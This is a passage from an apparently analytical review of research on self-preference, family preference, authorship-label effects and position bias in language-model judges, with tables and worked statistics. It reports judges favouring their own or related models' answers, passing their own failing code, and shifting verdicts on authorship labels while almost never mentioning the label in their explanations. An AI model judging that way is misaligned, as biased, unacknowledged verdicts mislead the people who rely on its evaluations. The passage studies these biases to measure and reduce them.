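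With reasoning, the surplus fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, which is more encouraging than the paper's text suggests. But the runs with reasoning cover far more cases (887 instead of 145 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU), so the figures with and without reasoning come from different sets of questions. It's hard to say how much of the change is due to reasoning.

### When the other mistake is better or worse

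The control works only if the two losing answers are about equally bad, and in the news summaries they weren't. On CNN, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries a 49.2% chance of being better than the rival's, but gave the control summaries 67.0%. On XSUM the figures were 47.2% and 70.0%. GPT-3.5 had similar gaps, so all four surpluses (own minus control) were between −18 and −23 points.

The control summaries for GPT-4 came from three newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, and GPT-4 may have judged them better than its own. It also chose them about two times in three over the rival that GPT-5's gold labels marked as better. That is more often than guessing would produce, so GPT-4 disagreed with GPT-5 about which summaries were good. The re-analysis therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Panickssery and colleagues found in the same setting.

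The opposite mismatch, with control answers worse than the judge's own, would inflate a strong judge's surplus. Roytburg and colleagues checked for mismatches in several ways. The control models' average win rate correlated closely with the judge's (0.85), which makes a large mismatch less likely overall. Leaving out control models from the judge's own family hardly changed the results, although a panel in which every family judges every other is a better test of family preference. They also repeated the analysis of the checkable tasks, once with only wrong answers that reached the same final answer as the judge's and once with only the two control models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

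| Judge | Surplus, all controls | Same final answer | Two models of closest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |

The figures are percentage points averaged over the three checkable datasets, with one standard error. The same-answer controls test whether a judge votes for C only because it rates C as correct. If so, it should support another model's C just as strongly. These three judges still favoured their own version, so something in the wording or reasoning must affect their votes.

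The results with controls of similar accuracy support the claim less strongly. The surplus for Qwen2.5-32B shrinks by two thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero, and the one for Qwen2.5-72B is only about two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues describe these checks as consistent with their main results. That is true of the direction for these three judges, but the size remains very uncertain. Some of the averages also don't match the main table. For example, Gemma-2-27B has a surplus of −6.8 points here with all controls, while its three entries in the main table average +3.6.

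Another of their arguments is weaker. They found that a judge is about as uncertain when it evaluates its own losing answers as when it evaluates other models', and took this as evidence that narcissism does not drive the votes. But they measured uncertainty with entropy, which is the same for a probability of 0.6 as for 0.4, so a judge that leaned towards its own wrong answers and equally strongly against other models' would pass this test.

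### When the gold label is the mistake

On AlpacaEval, where the gold label is a majority vote of three models, a perfectly fair judge can show a surplus because the labels contain errors. Suppose that a strong judge truly has the better answer on 50% of questions, that a weaker control model has it on 30%, and that the labels are wrong 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Truly worse, labelled as losing | Truly better, labelled as losing | Share of "losing" answers that were better |
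|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Control model's answers | 560 | 60 | 10% |

If the errors are independent, a judge that always picks the better answer will pick 20% of its own answers that were labelled as losing and 10% of the other model's. That 10-point gap arises without any self-preference, and it is close to Qwen2.5-32B's result on AlpacaEval (22.3% and 10.4%). A 20% error rate is plausible, since gold labels of this type disagreed with human verdicts on 26 of 100 pairs. Qwen2.5-32B may still be biased, but its AlpacaEval result can't establish that. The MMLU results are better evidence because the correct answers don't depend on another model's judgments.

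The sample sizes are another reason for caution. On MATH500 each judge has between 20 and 144 cases. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus of 20 points is based on only 20 cases, and its p-value implies a range of about 10 to 30 points. The AlpacaEval samples look much larger, but Qwen2.5-0.5B supposedly lost 1,476 times to a single rival on a benchmark with 805 instructions. Some instructions must have been counted more than once, and if the t-test treated the repeats as independent, the AlpacaEval p-values are too small.

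The text and the table also differ on Llama-3.1-8B's results on AlpacaEval. According to the text, its rate fell from 49% to 3.2%, the second lowest of the eight judges. The table gives 39.1% and 6.8 points, with four judges below it. The text must be wrong, because both of its figures fall outside the ranges in a breakdown by rival, where starting rates run from 38.8% to 41.5% and surpluses from 5.2 to 14.8 points. The error matters because this judge is the text's example of a bias that nearly vanished.

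### Equally good answers and newer judges

Most of these judges are from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 generations, which newer models have replaced. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 20 judges, many of them newer, with pairs of equally good answers instead of wrong ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. When three experts grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality, their groupings agreed with this rule on 79.8% of pairs.

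The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

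Under Yang and colleagues' formula, the subtraction can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though they argue that it does. Each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one. When the judge is consistent, one entry is a win and the other a loss, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes are. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in them would therefore show a surplus even if it judged everyone's bullet points the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 23-point deficit could likewise mean that it prefers a style it doesn't usually write in.

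## Self-preference when judges see no prose, only a label

Even with a matched control, the judge is still reading its own writing, so it may be responding to the style or the reasoning rather than to authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Songeun Chae and colleagues, 2026) removed the writing by having models select from a shared pool of text. The pool held 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models each chose the 20 most useful for writing one story, and repeated this until they had made 30 selections each, or 300 in total. All ten then scored every selection three times without knowing which model had made it. They gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, dimensionality (whether the constraints depend on one another) and tellability (whether the story would have a point).

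Every selection draws on the same sentences, so a judge can't recognise its own phrasing, though it might recognise a pattern in its choices. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar others identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Some models chose much more consistently than others. Going by the paper's overlap figures, two selections by GPT-5.5 shared 11 or 12 constraints on average, while two by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three. Random picks would share two, so Mistral had hardly any pattern to recognise.

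### Raw gaps in both directions

| Judge | Score for own selections | Score for others' selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
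| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Five of the gaps are statistically significant. Those of Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude favour the judge's own selections, while those of Grok and the smaller Qwen disfavour them. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi's gap is not good evidence of strong self-preference.

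To adjust for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

score = β₀ + β_S · is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection_id)

β₀ is the overall average, and is_self equals 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets are offsets that the model estimates from the data. Each judge gets one for how generous it is, each selector gets one for how good its selections are in general, and each selection gets one because the same 20 constraints receive 30 scores. Suppose the average is 4.5, the judge usually scores 0.6 below it, and its selections usually earn 0.8 above it. The model then expects the judge to give its own selections 4.7. If it gives them 5.0, the extra 0.3 counts towards β_S, the estimate of self-preference.

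With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181 (95% CI 0.13 to 0.23). It fell to +0.003 (95% CI −0.05 to 0.06) when the researchers dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every dimension.

### How much the null depends on two judges

The average self-preference disappears only when the two judges are excluded. The paper also credits its controls for quality and generosity, but with all ten judges, the average gap is +0.18 both with and without those controls. Each model appears once as judge and once as selector in the self-judgments, so differences in generosity and quality cancel out in the average before any adjustment. The controls do help explain why the gap is large for one judge and negative for another.

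Llama and Mistral matter so much, despite their own gaps being close to zero, probably because their selections were poor. The raw gaps of the other eight judges average +0.23, and for the model to bring that down to zero, those eight must have scored Llama's and Mistral's selections about a point lower than the rest. Llama and Mistral gave almost everything the same score, including their own weak selections. The model predicted that they would score those selections lower, so it counted the difference as self-preference.

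This is a variant of the problem with the guessing judge, which is a good reason to drop the two judges. The exclusion is also easier to defend because the researchers based it on the narrow spread of the judges' scores, not the size of their gaps. Still, the 81% describes these two judges and isn't a standard cut-off, and including them changes the main result.

The researchers also reran the analysis on all ten judges, this time letting the size of the self-preference vary from judge to judge. The estimate stayed at +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44 (p = 0.17). They correctly report no significant self-preference, but this is weak evidence that the effect is zero. The estimated standard deviation between judges was 0.41, so if their effects follow a bell curve, most would lie between about −0.6 and +1.0. With that much variation, ten judges are too few to distinguish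 an average of 0.18 from zero.

The narrow interval for the eight remaining judges comes from the simpler model, which assumes that all of them have the same self-preference. The interval describes the average of those eight and is of little use for predicting how another judge would behave. The average also hides opposite results on different scales. Kimi scored its own selections 2.28 points higher than others' for coherence but 1.04 lower for originality, while Grok scored its own 1.45 lower for coherence and 0.55 higher for originality.

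The experiment is decent evidence that judges don't generally favour their own choices, at least in this task. It can't rule out a preference that depends on wording, because the design removes differences in wording. It also doesn't contradict the extra self-preference that remained on checkable questions after matched controls.

### The same selection under two labels

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost the same when blind. The two average scores had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and the scores on each scale within one point. This gave 40 pairs per judge. Each judge then scored both selections separately, under a true label and a false one. The prompt described the selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Ten judges scored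 40 pairs each, in four combinations of selection and label, with three repeats, for a total of 4,800 runs.

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label raised scores by 0.43 points, while real authorship raised them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The small effect of real authorship is unsurprising, because the researchers had matched pairs that the judge already scored alike. The label effect doesn't depend on this matching, because the same selections appear in both columns.

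The self-label effect was also much more consistent than the blind gaps. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label, with increases ranging from 0.19 points (Llama) to 0.65 (the smaller Qwen). Leaving out Llama and Mistral raised the average slightly, to 0.47, so this result does not depend on excluding them.

The paper calls the bias bidirectional because most judges scored their "own" selections above the blind baseline and the "other" ones below it. Averaged over the ten judges, the bonus was 0.15 points and the penalty 0.28. This split is less certain than the total because only the labelled prompt included a statement that the constraints had been chosen as the most useful for writing a story, which could have moved the scores under both labels.

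The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after another model had evened out the style. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story constraints. Scores for novelty and excitement also rose, but the score for feasibility fell by 0.12. Because five scores were tested, the drop in feasibility (p = 0.016) could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the label doesn't simply raise every score.

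### Names, reputations and kinds of author

Earlier researchers had shown that labels can change a judge's verdict, but their labels carried more information than "yours" or "not yours". In the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on XSUM followed the author labels, but the labels had no clear effect on CNN summaries or on Llama 2.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for every title, with the posts carrying no model names, the correct names or swapped names. The table shows how often each judge picked its own post, depending on the name attached to it. Dashes mark combinations for which the paper's text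 gives no clear figure.

| Judge and real author | No name | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" | "Claude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% | – |
| Gemini | 45.3% | – | 11.3% | 51.4% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 54.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% |

Of the three judges, only Claude picked its own posts more often when they carried its name. Gemini picked its own posts far less often under its own name, and more often under Claude's. This looks more like a response to each model's reputation than a preference for anything labelled as the judge's own. Claude's 13-point gain under its own name needn't be self-preference either, because ChatGPT also picked Claude's posts 11 points more often when it saw Claude's name.

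The paper nevertheless states that, in one of the swapped conditions, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. It cites Gemini's 51.4% for posts labelled "Claude" and Claude's 54.2% for posts labelled "ChatGPT", but each judge had written those posts itself and saw them under another model's name. The numbers are also fragile, because the paper includes no significance tests and doesn't report the number of runs, though ten titles can't yield a figure like 11.32% without repeated runs.

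*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested labels that gave a kind of author instead of a model name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told that an answer came from a human, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source, and then the labels were swapped. On 100 pairs of short stories, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the second "LLM", and 62% of the time with the labels reversed. Gemini's rate fell from 83% to 61%. On factual explanations, the same swap changed the two judges' rates by only 4 and 6 points, which is weak evidence of an effect with 100 pairs. Both judges are LLMs themselves, so the human label outweighed any tendency they had to favour answers labelled as LLM-written.

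Judges also mark down text labeled as AI-written when the alternative isn't credited to a famous author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 13 models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. Correct labels lowered this to 29.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 64.1%. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar pattern, so Queneau's prestige can't be the whole explanation. Labels had a smaller effect on human readers, who chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped ones.

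This complicates the story-constraint result too. Chae and colleagues avoided model names to exclude reputation, but the label "another language model" identifies the selector as a machine, while "your own selection" does not. Some of the penalty for other models may therefore be a penalty for machines. A third label, such as "a human writer", would have helped separate the two.

Label effects also depend on the task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels hardly changed models' judgments of logical fallacies but did affect people's. In debates between models, labels can lead a model to favor a peer's answer over its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, let models revise their answers after seeing one from a peer. When the two disagreed on MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-32B was much more likely to adopt the peer's answer than to keep its own, a difference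 of 0.608. The difference fell to 0.024 when the researchers removed the words that showed which answer was whose.

### Hiding the author

An evaluation that presents two answers as A and B contains no authorship label, so these effects can't explain self-preference measured that way. They matter when a prompt names the models or labels the work under review as the judge's own. Omitting the attribution has no downside in either case.

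The attribution can also come from where the text appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that stating who wrote a piece of code usually moved a model's average rating by no more than half a point out of ten, while presenting the code as the model's own earlier reply moved it considerably more. Removing "you wrote this" from a prompt is therefore not enough if the conversation still shows who wrote the text. Putting the text into a fresh conversation fixes this.

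Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts reveals a label effect, but asking the judge for its reasons doesn't. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges in a follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Swapping "human" and "LLM" on short stories shifted choices by 7 to 45 points, yet the judges mentioned the label in at most 1.5% of their explanations. If an evaluation has to disclose the author, averaging the scores from both labellings at least prevents the label from favouring one side.

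Even without names, judges can favour their own answers because of style or content. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, showed judges unlabelled answers to reading-comprehension questions that the judge had got wrong and a rival had got right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made it less likely to choose that answer. The researchers expected self-preference to fall again when the judge also paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both were in its own style, but it rose. They concluded that, with the difference in style gone, the judges were choosing the answer they agreed with. Fixing that kind of error requires a judge that is more accurate on such questions, because hiding the author doesn't help.

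## Family preference in a panel where every model family judges every other

Models from the same family share much of their training and tend to write alike, so a judge that favours its own style may also favour answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered the same 194 prompts, taken from MT-Bench and two similar collections. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders. Six pairs per prompt, two orders and four judges gave 9,312 judgments in total.

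An answer got one point if it won in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, as it did in more than half of the pairs, each answer got half a point. A judge's support for a family is the average points it gave that family's answers, and 0.5 is neutral.

### Comparing along rows and down columns

The obvious test for family preference compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. Another test compares a judge's support for its own family with the support other judges give that family. In a table with one row per judge and one column per judged family, the first test compares values within a row and the second within a column. The two tests give very different results.

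| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Row gap | Other judges' average support for this family | Column lift (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

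The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 percentage points more support than the other judges did. The row gap makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair because it doesn't account for how the other judges rated each family's answers. They gave Qwen's answers above-average support (0.544) and Yi's answers well below average (0.421).

The algebra shows what goes wrong. Each judge's support for a family can be split into three parts:

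support = 0.5 + b + g

Here b is the family's general strength, meaning how far its average support from all four judges lies above or below 0.5. The last term, g, is whatever this particular judge adds or subtracts. Every comparison has one point to share out, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5. If its own family gets b + g above that, the other three must average (b + g)/3 below it. Within a column, b is the same for every judge, and the g terms of the four judges sum to zero. So:

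row gap = (b + g) + (b + g)/3 = 4/3 × (b + g)

column lift = g + g/3 = 4/3 × g

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same preference for their own family (g = 0.057), but Qwen's answers are strong (b = 0.063) and Yi's are weak (b = −0.060). The row gap combines preference with answer strength, so it overstates Qwen's preference and is close to zero for Yi. Across the four families, the row gap has a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength.

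The lift is larger than the Qwen judge's own bias because each of the other judges favours its own family at Qwen's expense. If all four judges are equally biased, the lift is 4/3 of the Qwen judge's bias, and a quarter of it comes from the other judges. An unbiased judge would then give Qwen about 5.7 points less than the Qwen judge does, rather than 7.6.

### How much weight the lift can bear

The lift averages 6.7 points across the four families (95% CI 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues also varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The lift was positive in all 72 versions but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

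A judge that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply will give strong families more support, whether or not it is related to them. The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four, and Qwen was the strongest family, so some of its lift may come from better judging rather than family preference. Better judging can't explain the result for Yi, whose judge gave extra support to its own family's weak answers.

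The family preference depends less on the Qwen judge than the researchers' own check suggests. They report that the overall lift falls from 6.7 to 3.7 points without that judge, but most of the drop comes from answer quality, the confounder they had just removed. Their overall figure is the average support in same-family cells minus the average in all other cells, and this cancels out quality only if every family has a judge. Without the Qwen judge, Qwen's strong answers count only towards the average that is subtracted. Comparing within columns for the three remaining families, which the published averages make possible, gives a lift of 6.3 points.

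The lift may not be purely a preference for relatives, because some judges may have scored their own answers. The researchers write that no judge did, but they don't say whether the larger or the smaller model in each family wrote the answers. The larger models were the judges for the main result, and the smaller ones judged the same answers in a rerun at full numerical precision. Unless a third model wrote the answers, the judges in one of these runs were scoring their own. The two lifts were nearly identical (6.7 and 6.6 points), so this may not matter much.

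### What the human labels can and can't settle

Awuni and colleagues also had three people with graduate training label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. The researchers dropped one labeller under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.482 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For 248 of those pairs, the researchers added the agreed label to a regression that predicted the judges' verdicts. The same-family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382.

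Weak agreement between labellers limits the check, but the panel's design limits it more. All four judges saw every pair, so each pair had one judge from the same family as the better answer and one from the same family as the worse answer. The human label was therefore unrelated to family membership, and adding it could hardly have changed the coefficient, whatever the labellers had decided. This crossed design rules out average quality as an explanation even without the labels.

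The labels would be more useful for checking whether the extra support is deserved. They could show whether the related judge was wrong more often than the unrelated judges when people preferred the other family's answer. The paper doesn't report this comparison. The lift shows that judges disagree along family lines, but the Yi judge could in principle be right about Yi's answers and the other three wrong.

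### Human scores and rubrics

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did use human scores as the standard. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models and three trained annotators per answer scored the results for qualities such as completeness and correctness. The researchers then fitted a regression along these lines:

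judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + bonus for itself + bonus for its relatives

GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The preference was small, but so were the differences between the models. The researchers note that the 0.02 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the self-preference they measured.

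This regression measures an answer's quality only by its human score. The annotators' average agreement beyond chance was 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Noisy human scores correct for only part of the difference in quality, and the rest can end up in the bonuses, so a fair judge from a strong family could seem to favour that family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When they replaced the human scores with other models' scores, the bonuses for GPT and Claude remained. The bonuses also remained when they removed the two weakest models, though the self-preference estimates shrank slightly. Because all nine models judged all nine sets of answers, a column comparison of the same data would avoid the problem.

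The result may also depend on the format. In rubric grading, a judge decides whether one answer meets one specific criterion, such as containing no commas, without comparing it to a rival answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges this way and measured how often they passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. The table shows this error rate for relatives' answers divided by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no family preference. It covers the largest judge from each family and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B.

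| Judge | Following instructions (IFEval) | Passing code tests (LiveCodeBench) | Medical advice (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

A program checks the criteria in the first two columns, and a majority vote of five models sets the standard for medical advice. Most ratios are close to 1, and the Llama judge was stricter with models from its own family on medical advice. The two GPT judges stand out on code. GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of failing tests by unrelated models, so its ratio of 11.91 means it passed about 22% of failing tests by GPT-oss-120B.

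This ratio is a row comparison, since it keeps the judge fixed and changes the author. If GPT models make subtler mistakes than other models, any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues addressed this for GPT-5's own code by using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own failure as the other model's. These comparisons use fewer than 250 tests each, and a single bug can fail several tests of the same program, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but it need not come from a preference for GPT-5's style. A model that misreads a problem when writing the program may misread it the same way when grading.

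### The same comparison with 2026 models

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran a column comparison with much newer models. They had two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the sources hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (95% CI 1.18 to 1.26). The difference ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

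As with Yi, the preference can be hard to see when a judge's own answers are weak. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers above a competitor's only 30.2% and 18.8% of the time, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower. The preference can also be hard to see when the answers are strong. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges already ranked that answer about second on average, so its score of 0.97 is nearly the highest it could have got.

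Judges also placed answers from their family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and Ansari and colleagues write that their analysis can't separate family preference from self-preference. But their two averages do allow a rough separation. Suppose a judge places its own answer s places higher than judges from other families do, and its sibling's answer t places higher. The family figure is the average of the two, so (s + t)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure compares the judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives about 1.39 places for the judge's own answer and 1.16 for its sibling's.

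The judges extend most of their apparent self-preference to answers by a sibling model. Showing model names slightly reduced the self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so names don't explain it. The study has not yet established whether the judges' preferences are mistaken, because the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete.

### Familiar wording as an explanation

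Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge by averaging the log probabilities that the judge assigned to the tokens in the answer's first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, so judges typically gave each token in a same-family answer about twice the probability as in other answers (e^0.69 ≈ 2). When the researchers added the difference in predictability between the two answers to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant (p = 0.006).

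The researchers stress that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of regression, adding a predictor can by itself change the other coefficients. Something else could also make an answer both predictable and well liked. For example, two models trained on similar examples would write alike and learn similar standards for a good answer. The judge would then favour its relative for meeting those standards, and predictability would only be a by-product. But the opening 400 characters are a crude measure of how familiar a long answer is, and a better measure might have explained more of the effect.

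Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had proposed this explanation two years earlier. They grouped pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by the difference in perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model, and compared the judges' choices with those of human voters. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, the same four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, which suggests that authorship itself added little.

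GPT-4 had by far the highest self-preference score in the study, but it was missing from this test because its perplexities were not available. It agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, for a score of 0.52. As with Saito and colleagues' verbosity score, voters' mistakes could produce this score even if the judge had no bias. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so if 7% of all votes were mistakes, a judge that always recognised the better answer would also score 0.52.

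Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity as the explanation. They repeated their analysis for nine open judges using only the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the preference should disappear in this subset. The self-preference ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for following instructions, and only the last was statistically compatible with no self-preference. But that quarter is broad enough that a judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable ones in it.

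Asking the judges whether they had written each answer revealed a clearer split. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers of its own that a judge claimed and 0.72 for those it did not claim. This could reflect self-recognition, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program it judges correct.

### Why the earlier experiments found so little

The positive results conflict less than they seem to with the two preceding experiments, in which much or all of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The apparent conflict comes partly from overstating those null results. Roytburg and colleagues found a significant surplus in about half of their combinations of judge and dataset, and they write that they do not dispute that self-preference exists.

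Their matched control also removes the effect of guessing, which the column comparison does not. Suppose that Qwen's answer is wrong in 300 of 1,000 pairs. The Qwen judge lacks the same knowledge, so it guesses and votes for the wrong answer 150 times. Judges from other families notice the error 80% of the time, so each votes for the wrong answer only 60 times. The 90 extra votes give Qwen a column lift of 9 points, although its judge has no preference for Qwen's writing.

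So some of the 6.7 points could come from shared ignorance, which probably matters less for open-ended requests, the majority of the panel's prompts, than for maths or code. The column comparison uses the same answer throughout, so it doesn't depend on two wrong answers being equally bad.

The story-constraint experiment differs in a more basic way because it removed the models' own wording entirely. If judges favour their own answers because the wording is familiar to them, then wording is the mediator, and the experiment removed it along with the confounder. The familiarity explanation therefore predicts a result near zero for such a task.

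Chae and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They argue that each model's selections still followed a recognisable pattern, so a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it and it should have favoured them. However, they did not measure how predictable the selections were to the judges. A model can habitually choose certain sentences even if they are not much easier for it to predict than the others in the pool. They also point out that familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical selection, but this only shows that labels have an effect of their own.

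Judges probably favor answers from their own family, largely because of wording or standards that the family shares, and they probably don't need to know who wrote an answer to do so. The evidence does not yet distinguish the effect of familiar wording from that of shared standards or shared mistakes. In the earlier rewriting experiments, giving both answers the same style reduced the bias in the test by Chen and colleagues but increased it in Mahbub and Feng's.

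### An experiment that would decide

Awuni and colleagues suggest varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. To extend their panel this way, each family could paraphrase the answers of all four families, and all four judges could compare the results. The researchers could then calculate one column lift for the family that supplied the content and another for the family that supplied the wording. A paraphraser that generally improves or damages answers would not distort these lifts, because every judge would see the same versions.

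If familiar wording is responsible, the Qwen judge will give extra support to Yi's answers in Qwen's words, but not to Qwen's answers in Yi's words. If shared knowledge or standards are responsible, it will do the reverse. Collecting several paraphrases from each model would allow a comparison of more and less predictable versions within one family's style. Some questions should have checkable answers, with matched wrong answers from other families, to show whether the extra support leads to wrong verdicts. Having one outside model paraphrase everything would also help, because it would be the closest equivalent of the story-constraint test in ordinary prose. If wording explains the whole effect, the lift should again be close to zero.

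## Position: what swapping the order of answers shows

In the panel of four model families, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in more than half of the pairs. Awuni and colleagues averaged out this order effect to measure family preference, but it is also a finding. Testing for it is easier than testing for self-preference or family preference because it doesn't require gold labels.

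Swapping two answers can't change which one is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that a judge that changes its choice after a swap is wrong in at least one of the two orders, whatever the right answer is. The swap test doesn't show which choice was wrong, and a judge that picks the worse answer both times passes it.

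In a related test, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gives the judge two identical answers, so any verdict except a tie is an error. A judge can pass this test and still have a position bias, as the three MT-Bench judges did.

### Noise or a preferred slot

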